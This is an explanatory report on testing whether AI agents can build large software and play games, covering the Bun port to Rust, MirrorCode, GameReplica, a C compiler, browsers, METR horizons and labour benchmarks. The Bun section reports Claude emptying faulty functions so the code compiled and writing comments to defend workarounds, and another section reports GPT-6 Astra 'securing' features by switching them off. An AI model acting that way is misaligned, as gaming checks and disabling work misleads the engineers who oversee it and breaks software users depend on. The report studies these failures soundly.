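| *Pokémon* | No | No fixed allowance | Little time pressure | Estimate for a ten-year-old |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | Partly | No | Turn-based | Estimate for top players |
| *Earthborne Rangers* | Mostly, with rules supplied | Roughly | Turn-based | 13 recruits |
| *Portal* | No | No fixed allowance | No, paused | None |

A better test could use twenty full-length games that studios have finished but not released, including action, strategy and story games. Developers would have to submit their models before the testers chose the games, and nobody could adjust a model or its harness afterwards. Each model would get the same screen, sound and controls as a person, with no position data or web access.

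Every player, human or machine, could then have 50 hours with each game. If a developer ran ten copies of a model that shared notes, the testers would have to add up the hours of all ten. The testers could not equalise experience of other games, since a strong human player has spent years on them and a model may have trained on thousands. But they could make sure that no player had more experience of the test game than the others.

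The clock would run while the machine was thinking, which would rightly put slow models at a disadvantage in action games. A very fast machine might win by clicking fifty times a second without playing intelligently. The testers could limit everyone to a click rate that people can manage, and publish a second result without the limit.

The human players would have to be among the best in the world. A new game has no champions, so the testers could recruit people who have won tournaments in similar games and offer large prizes for high scores. The 13 people who played *Earthborne Rangers* are a useful sample of motivated players, but even the best of them might lose to a professional.

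The games would also need room above the best human score. A person has already achieved all 21 objectives in *Earthborne Rangers*, so no machine can do better there. Head-to-head matches and games that record how quickly a player finishes avoid this problem. If the measure is a win rate, it would take about seventy runs each to show that a machine that wins 95 percent of the time is better than a person who wins 85 percent.

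To pass, the machine might have to beat the best human in at least eighteen of the twenty games. Paying five professionals per game $100 an hour to practice would cost $500,000, about half of what Marcus and Brundage allow for computing on a single task.

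## Rebuilding a program that already exists: the Bun port and replication tests

Task six in Marcus and Brundage's bet requires over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. AI agents have already written much larger programs when they had a finished program to match, which is a more exact guide than a description.

A *specification* defines what a program must do. It can be a written document, a set of tests or an existing program to be matched. An existing program is a more complete specification than any document, even a published standard for a compiler or a browser, because anyone unsure what should happen in an unusual case can run it and see.

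### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite Bun in another language, Rust. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is his own account of the project, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

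Sumner switched languages because of recurring memory bugs. A program has to release, exactly once, each piece of memory it reserves. If it doesn't release the memory, its memory use keeps growing. If it releases a piece twice or uses one after releasing it, it may crash. Zig programmers write most of the clean-up code themselves. Rust adds it automatically, and the Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

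The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner divided the rewrite into about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each workflow was a loop that gave tasks to many copies of Claude until none were left. The main stages were:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide. A workflow then worked out how long each item in memory had to last, which the Zig code didn't state.
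2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked yet.
3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. A workflow sorted them by part of the program and shared them out among 64 copies of Claude.
4. Claude got Bun's basic commands running, then ran its tests and fixed whatever failed.

At most stages one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner hid the writer's reasoning from the reviewers because he thinks a model, like a person, is biased towards accepting its own code. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would free it later, but then freed that memory too. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

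The port counted as finished once it passed Bun's tests. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the original and the port. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after Claude first ran them on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, after 11 days of work, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the code.

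When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same folder disrupted each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, Claude got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to defend its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. The project needed an engineer who knew Bun well enough to notice such workarounds.

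The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun thoroughly would have needed about a year. At $200,000 each, they would have cost $600,000, so the saving in time is more striking than the saving in money. Sumner's estimate is a guess by an employee of the company that sells the model, but the port is clearly real. Claude Code has used the port since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

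By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 things that the port had broken. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version runs it only in test builds, so the released program never added the file, and live page updates broke for some developers. Claude had also left a placeholder number in the code by mistake, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

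The team has fixed all 19 bugs that got past both the tests and the reviewers. The new version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. After 2,000 builds in a row in one test, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

### MirrorCode: the source code is hidden

Claude could read every line of the original Bun. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with the evaluation group METR, in which the model can run the original program but can't read its code. The model also gets the documentation and some example tests, and has to write a program that behaves identically, without web access or human help.

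The 25 programs range from small command-line tools to interpreters for programming languages. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of early results, gives the sizes of four: choose (931 lines), cal (984), gotree (16,905) and Pkl (61,461).

Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the output matches exactly on all of them. Epoch AI hides an average of 34 percent of the tests from the model while it works, so the model can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. It also can't pass by calling the original program, because the finished code runs on a separate system that doesn't have it. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded.

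Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the model between 6 and 49 times as fast. The range is so wide because the human time was estimated rather than measured.

The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect, but they failed because a program must pass every test. That rule is very demanding, because a program that handled 99.9 percent of inputs correctly would have only a 14 percent chance of passing all 2,001 tests, assuming its errors were independent.

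When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model could solve the most complex tasks. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. A single attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

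All three models are now out of date. Epoch AI has since started a leaderboard that leaves out the smallest programs and gives most attempts a larger budget, up to 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

### GameReplica: only the pixels are visible

A harder version of the problem also removes the documentation and example tests. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 puzzle and board games, including Sokoban, Reversi and the Tower of Hanoi. An agent can click, drag, press keys, restart the game and take screenshots. It has two hours to write a list of the rules it has worked out and a web page that reproduces the game.

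Each game comes in five versions. The easiest has only the core rules, while harder ones have larger boards and extra rules, such as locks that need keys or a limit on the number of moves. The designers required that a player be able to discover every rule by playing.

Each replica gets three scores:

- **Rules:** how much of a hidden list of the game's rules appears in the agent's own list, with half marks for a partly correct rule
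- **Implementation:** the share of the hidden rules that the replica's code carries out
- **Appearance:** how well screenshots of the replica match the original on features such as layout and colour

The overall score is the average of the scores for rules, implementation and appearance. Suppose a game has 20 rules, and the agent lists nine correctly and four partly. With half credit for the partly correct ones, it scores (9 + 2) ÷ 20, or 55 percent, for rules. If its code carries out 13 of the 20 rules, it scores 65 percent for implementation. If it also scores 93 percent for appearance, its overall score is 71 percent. One language model does the marking and another checks it.

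| Model | Rules | Implementation | Appearance | Overall | Overall, easiest version | Overall, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2% | 67.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 39.4% | 62.8% | 43.0% | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6% | 13.6% | 31.3% | 17.8% | 25.2% | 11.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% |
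| Deepseek-Flash | 1.1% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Every model copied the games' appearance better than their rules, and implemented the rules better than it listed them, even though only the lists could earn half marks. The agents' code evidently followed some rules that their lists left out, so the first column probably understates what the agents had discovered.

Qiao and colleagues classed 88 percent of Opus 4.8's replicas as "faithful". The label is generous, because a replica qualifies if its rules and implementation scores average 50 percent and its appearance score is at least 60, so a chess program with only half the rules could qualify. Of Deepseek-Flash's 125 replicas, 102 were unrecognisable.

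A language model compared each failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same game to find out where it went wrong. The weaker models mostly failed before writing any of the game's code. Their most common mistake was writing scripts to decode the screenshots byte by byte instead of looking at them. This accounted for 36 of the 60 Deepseek-Flash failures examined and 23 of Grok 4.5's 52. Other agents misread the rules or began coding too soon, and Grok 4.5 often judged a faulty replica to be correct. Collecting more evidence didn't reliably help. Grok 4.5 took an average of 74 screenshots per game, compared with 23 for Opus 4.8.

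Opus 4.8 scored 71.6 percent on GameReplica but 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, partly because only ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves. A model that recognises a Sokoban board also already knows how Sokoban works and mainly has to look for changes, so GameReplica is a less severe test of discovery than its design suggests.

### Why a reference makes the problem easier

An agent with a reference program can pick an input, run both programs, compare the outputs and change its own code until they match. Nobody has to decide whether an output is good, so the agent can repeat this thousands of times without waiting for a person. AlphaZero could practise so much because it had a simulator and a clear result, and the original program gives the agent both. A reference also makes it easier to divide the work among many agents, because each failing test is a small task that ends when the test passes.

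Having the original program helps most when its behavior is easy to compare with the copy's. In MirrorCode, a computer can instantly check whether two pieces of text are identical, but in GameReplica, the agent has to think of moves that would reveal a rule and then interpret what it sees. If it doesn't play long enough to reach the move limit, for example, it may never learn that the limit exists.

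Searching for a match can also go wrong. Two programs that agree on every input tried may differ on the next one, as Bun's 19 regressions showed. An agent may satisfy a check without doing the work, as Claude did when it emptied functions to make the code compile. The new program may also reproduce the original's faults, and the Rust port copied at least one error from the Zig code. The Rust version also failed one test because it was better than the original. The test passed only if Bun could not read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version could.

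### Is this translation or creation?

One objection to all these results is that the machines are translating software, not creating it. This is largely true of Bun. Sumner asked for Rust code that looked like the Zig code, and nobody had to decide what Bun should do. Claude did have to work out things the original left open, including how to split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, but an engineer who could do that might still be unable to invent Bun. People do get credit for this kind of work, though. Sumner started Bun by porting part of another tool, line by line, from Go to Zig.

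The objection is weaker against MirrorCode, where the model has no code to translate and must design the program's structure itself. But it may have memorised the original, because the programs are open source and were probably in its training data. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. About half the leaderboard's tasks also require Ada, a language with relatively little public code, so a model that had memorised the original would usually still have to rework it. The model still doesn't have to decide what the program should do, because someone else had already made those decisions, as with gotree's 40 commands.

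These tests can show that a machine works faster or more cheaply than people do, but not that it designs software better, since a perfect copy scores 100 percent. The Bun port is impressive for both its speed and its cost. It does not meet task six of the bet, because Claude started from half a million lines of code and the result had bugs.

Defenders of these tests can reply that much commercial programming also involves rebuilding existing software. Companies move old systems to new languages and rebuild products they no longer want to pay a supplier for. This is plausible, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much programming is like this. The amount may grow as the price of such work falls. Sumner says his team would never have ported Bun by hand, because it would have meant a year without fixes or new features. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes,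 concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language "in roughly a week or two".

Few companies are as well prepared as Bun was. A forty-year-old payroll system may have hardly any tests, and everyone who knew why it rounds a certain figure down may have retired. An agent could get around some of this by running the old system on many inputs and recording the outputs as tests. The bigger problem is that customers rarely want an exact copy. They want the payroll system to work as before, except for new tax rules and fixes to things staff have complained about for years, and the old system's outputs can't be used to check those changes.

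## Writing a new program from a description in words

The coding task in the bet requires a machine to write a new program. It must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert user. Marcus and Brundage add that gluing together existing libraries doesn't count. Unlike with Bun, there is no original to run, so people have to decide what the program should do in every case and judge whether it does it.

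### What a description leaves open

In her essay *The Door Problem*, the game designer Liz England uses a door to show how much a short description omits. Willison quotes some of her questions: whether doors can be locked, how a player can tell a door that will open later from one that never will, and whether all the players in a multiplayer game need to see a door open at the same moment. A programmer told only to "add a door" has to ask about these details or guess.

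A machine can also follow an instruction but miss its purpose. Jacob Sansbury is developing an online game called Spawn with a swarm of AI agents that use more than $3 million of tokens a month. When his company had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, Astra secured the insecure features by switching them off, and the game stopped working.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra expected this kind of trouble in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). He argued that the strictness of formal languages is useful because it rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongue. He thought ordinary language feels natural largely because it lets people say nonsense that isn't obvious.

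In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, separated the essential work of deciding what a program must do and designing it from the accidental work of expressing that design in code. He thought the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build. He also pointed out that a tool that speeds up only the accidental work can save no more time than that work takes. If the accidental work takes half of a project's time, eliminating it makes the project only twice as fast. For the project to become ten times as fast, the accidental work would have to take at least nine-tenths of the time.

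Dialogue partly answers both men. Dijkstra was thinking of a machine that obeys instructions, whereas a language model is trained on descriptions of thousands of doors and can generate questions about the unusual ones. Brooks held that clients can't fully specify a program in advance, and he recommended building quick prototypes for them to try. An agent can now produce a prototype within an hour, so the bet's second route, through conversations with a non-expert, is probably more realistic. But users can correct only the errors they notice, and a shopkeeper who tries a new till program for an afternoon won't discover that it miscalculates the tax on refunds after a change of rate.

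Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, whom Willison (2026) cites, predicts that AI will make it mainstream, because generated code needs stronger checking and language models make the difficult proof languages easier to use.

Someone still has to write the formal specification and make sure it matches what the user wants. For a sorting program, it isn't enough to require that the output be in ascending order, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Most programmers would spot that omission, but the formal specification for a payroll system might run to thousands of lines and contain mistakes that are harder to spot. Brooks had already pointed out that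 even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification.

### The chance that 10,000 lines contain no bug

Without a proof, nobody can establish that a large program has no bugs. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Even a program that only adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

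Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, and different samples turn up different bugs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used two methods of random testing on existing and AI-written versions of ten utility programs. One method found 7 crashes and the other found 10, with none in common, so there are probably more that neither found. The two methods also found 7 hangs. Of the 24 failures, 19 were in the existing versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. Random testing of this kind doesn't detect wrong answers, but the results suggest that ordinary human software doesn't meet the standard of being "bug-free" either.

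A simple calculation shows how demanding it is. If each line has the same small chance of containing a defect, independently of the others, then:

chance of no defects = (1 − defects per line)^(number of lines)

| Defects per 1,000 lines | Expected defects in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The bet also requires the machine to succeed "reliably". At the lowest rate in the table, the chance of writing ten such programs in a row without a defect is again only 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of writing a single program without a defect, a machine would have to average no more than about one defect per 195,000 lines.

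For comparison, the Bun port had 19 known regressions, or about 0.036 per thousand lines of the original. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have a 70 percent chance of having none. However, the rate counts only regressions that people had already found, and the project had an original to copy.

Defects cluster, so clean programs are more common than the table's assumption of independence implies. Suppose ten programs contain ten defects between them. If the defects fall at random, about 35 percent of the programs will be clean on average, but if all ten are in one badly misunderstood program, the other nine will be clean. However, a model that misunderstands time zones may repeat the mistake in every program it writes, and a second copy of the model may overlook it for the same reason. Many faults also come from the way two parts interact. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred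 can form 4,950, so a defect rate measured on small programs may be too low for large ones.

The judges of the bet will have to replace "bug-free" with a standard they can check, such as "skilled testers found no serious fault in a month". They would also need a fairly large sample, because if a machine wrote twenty programs and the testers found nothing wrong with any of them, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

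### A C compiler for $20,000

The C programming language has a published standard and decades of accumulated tests, so a C compiler is easier to describe than most new software. In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in two weeks. It has 100,000 lines, ten times as many as the bet requires, and cost just under $20,000.

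Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked copies of Claude to write a compiler from scratch in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified a few features of the design and left the rest to Claude. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on the task, merged its changes with the others' and started again. The copies had no internet access, and the compiler uses only Rust's standard library, but the model had presumably learned a lot about existing compilers in training.

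Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw Claude making mistakes. He warned that Claude solves the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

The Linux kernel caused a particular difficulty. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got round this by bringing in GCC, an established compiler:

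1. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler did the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, GCC took over some of those files, which narrowed down where the fault was.

Different agents could then work on different files. But the last stage of the project therefore depended on a finished program of the same kind, much as the Bun port did, and a customer who wants something new can't provide one.

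The compiler built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game *Doom*, and passed 99 percent of most test suites. It also had serious faults:

- It could not produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The code came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler handed that stage to GCC.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable file, were still buggy.
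- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with every optimisation turned off.
- It failed to build some projects, so it could not simply replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Those limits had been rising quickly. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

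*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed. He thought AI was automating implementation and so making design and judgement more important, which is roughly what Brooks's division of the work would predict.

### Two web browsers

Web browsers also have detailed public standards. In January 2026 the programming-tool company Cursor announced that its agents had written a browser called FastRender. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code.

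Coordination was the difficult part. When Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, gave all the agents equal status, they held on to tasks for too long, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three. They also avoided the hard problems. Lin then split the agents into planners, which divided up the work, and workers, which each completed a single task. Another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

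*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. Lin could stop a run but not steer it. He had given the agents the web standards and sample images of correctly displayed pages, and they compared those images with their own screenshots.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The blog post *Cursor implied success without evidence* objected that the code did not compile and that Cursor had not identified a version that did. Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working window in which pages were legible and looked mostly correct, though Google's home page had wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them.

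The agents had also switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, because their own version wasn't ready. They had used outside libraries too, including one that handles some of the page layout. Lin admitted that the agents should perhaps have written some of those parts themselves, but his instructions hadn't told them to. Under the terms of the bet, the judges would have to decide how much of this was gluing.

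A programmer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. Willison tried it and found that it displayed his blog almost perfectly, apart from a missing image.

| | Claude's C compiler | FastRender | One-agent browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Over 1 million, later about 1.6 million | 20,000 |
| Time | 2 weeks | About a week for the longest run | 3 days |
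| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 | 1 |
| Reported cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | Not stated |
| Human's main role | Writing tests | Designing the system of agents | Directing the agent throughout |

FastRender is more ambitious than the one-agent browser, but it is unlikely to be eighty times as capable. The comparison suggests that an expert who directs one agent closely can greatly reduce the computing needed. It also shows that a threshold of 10,000 lines is a poor measure of difficulty, since a worse programmer may need more lines for the same job.

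### When the user can't program

The second route in the bet has a non-expert user, who can't read the code and recognise a bad decision as Carlini, Lin and embedding-shapes could. In March 2025 the Guardian journalist Rich Pelley asked seven people to build a copy of *Pac-Man*, the 1980 arcade game, with AI. In *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*, Marcus reports that it did not go well and notes that the game's rules fit on a page. He asks how anyone who couldn't get *Pac-Man* right in 2025 would build a high-quality *Zelda* clone a year later.

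*Creating valentine-themed pacman game using AI* (2026) describes a similar attempt from February 2026. The writer gave Claude Code a written specification for a version of Pac-Man with heart-shaped pellets, but the agent handled collisions inconsistently and often broke features that had worked. The same specification led to a working game in Google's AI Studio, where the writer described one feature at a time. This fits the argument for dialogue, but the writer changed both the tool and the method, so either could explain the improvement.

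The Swedish accountant Jonathan Bjerk, who knew only some HTML and CSS, began working with ChatGPT in May 2025 and built a mobile game called Curve Clash, according to PocketGamer.biz's *AI was my engineering team, not my creative director*. His case shows that a non-programmer can build a game this way, but not how often such attempts succeed, because journalists rarely interview people who gave up.

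The tools have since become much better. In August 2026 Willison gave GPT-5.6 Sol a short description of a game about thieving raccoons. After 52 minutes and $23.28 of computing at standard prices, he had a playable game set in a museum, but every raccoon had a giant black eyeball floating over its head. The agent had looked at screenshots while working but missed the problem. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres, then typed "Fix it", and the agent did. By October he thought models had reached a turning point in making games from loose descriptions. He says he got a fun strategy game partly by telling Claude to make it "a LOT more fun".

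Willison is an experienced programmer, but anybody could have written those messages. Success by non-experts is therefore more plausible than it was in 2025, at least for games, where most faults are visible and harmless. Repeating the *Guardian*'s exercise with a few dozen people, current models and a program whose faults are harder to see and more harmful, such as a booking system that takes payments, would provide much better evidence than any of these anecdotes.

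### Measuring ability by the length of the task

Single projects are hard to compare, so METR measures how long a task a model can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score.
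2. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where it has no measurement.
3. It runs each model on each task several times.
4. It fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

A model has a 50 percent chance of success on a task as long as its horizon, and k measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and k is 1. It has an 80 percent chance on tasks of 3 hours, but a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 7 minutes. A customer who sees the 12-hour figure and gives the model a day and a half of work should expect it to fail half the time.

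The gap was even wider in METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which put the 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or never finish it.

METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. This requires enough tasks that the model fails. Few of METR's tasks take people more than 16 hours, so the estimate for a model that completes nearly all the shorter ones depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and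 in May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was below 16 hours but was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

The 10,000-line program is far outside this range. If an engineer finishes 50 tested lines a day, a round number for illustration, the program takes 200 working days, or 1,600 hours, which is a hundred times METR's limit. The method also depends on automatic scoring, so it favours tasks with a clear specification.

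### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the most widely quoted programming benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code. The change counts as correct if the code then passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required particular names or features that the description never mentioned, so they accepted only one of the possible answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

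About 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole set, are faulty. A model that wrote sound code without having seen the answers could lose up to 16 percentage points on them, while one that had memorized the original solution might pass. Above a certain score, the benchmark may therefore measure memory more than skill. Auditors have also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

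Professional software developers checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release, hence the name. If tests for 500 small changes can be unreliable even after that check, the judges of a new 10,000-line program should expect some of their own tests to be wrong.

### From more code to more finished software

Programmers in ordinary companies use these tools every day, and their output shows whether the extra code leads to more finished software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before they are added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers over 28 months.

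The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI, relative to other developers in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The tools weren't assigned at random, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that chance could explain, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

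The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44 percent in newer projects but only 12 percent in those begun before 2022. This difference matters because many companies' most important programs are old.

Reviewing came under strain because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers reversed changes at the same rate as before, so quality does not seem to have collapsed. But that rate doesn't include subtle faults that nobody has noticed yet, and with fewer people reading the code, fewer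 faults may be noticed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, the effect shrank at each step towards a finished product:

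| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple version with equal weights and fixed human effort, doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. This is a modern form of Brooks's limit, and it holds only while the later steps still need people. At He and colleagues' company, AI had already taken over much of one of those steps.

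A program can be released and still find few users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in all four, though by very different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. This may be because the additional apps are poor or because good apps are harder to find among so many, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own staff, which may be very useful to a small number of people and never appear in a store.

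## The Remote Labor Index: 240 paid freelance projects

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI turned 240 freelance projects into a benchmark, the Remote Labor Index (RLI). A client had ordered each project and a person had delivered it, so the RLI gives a more direct test of whether a machine could have done a job somebody wanted done than counts of software releases and downloads do.

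*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mainly measures the *automation rate*, which is the percentage of projects that human evaluators judge a machine to have completed at least as well as the freelancer did. The best score was 2.5 percent when the index launched and 41.3 percent about a year later.

### Where the projects came from

The freelance marketplace Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues dropped the categories that didn't suit a standard test, advertised in the rest and hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The freelancers sold them 550 pieces of past work for an average of $41 each. They removed clients' names and faces and excluded projects that were incomplete or that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser. They also added about 40 projects from elsewhere, mostly digital work they had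 found online and had permission to use.

The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the most common.

| | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $633 | $22,500 |
| Freelancer's working time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 450 hours |

The mean price divided by the mean hours is about $22 an hour, so this is mostly modestly paid work. The freelancers reported both the prices and the hours. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) find the hours fairly believable because they correlate well with the prices. The correlation is weak support, since a freelancer who has forgotten how long a job took may estimate the hours from the fee.

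### One project from brief to verdict

One of the ten projects that the team has made public is the redesign of an apartment, which took the freelancer 22 hours. The client wanted three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three realistic pictures and a 3D model, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. The client also wanted lighting, electrical and flooring plans for the chosen layout, and a clean digital copy of the official floor plan. In the set-up of July 2026, a machine's attempt goes as follows:

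1. The system receives the written brief, a scan of the floor plan, photographs, measurements and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. It doesn't see the freelancer's work, and it can't ask the client anything.
2. It works on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and has up to 24 hours and a powerful graphics processor. It can spend $50 on computing, or $150 if it is Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token.
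3. A separate AI agent inspects the result as a demanding client would. The system then revises its work until this critic is satisfied or the money runs out.
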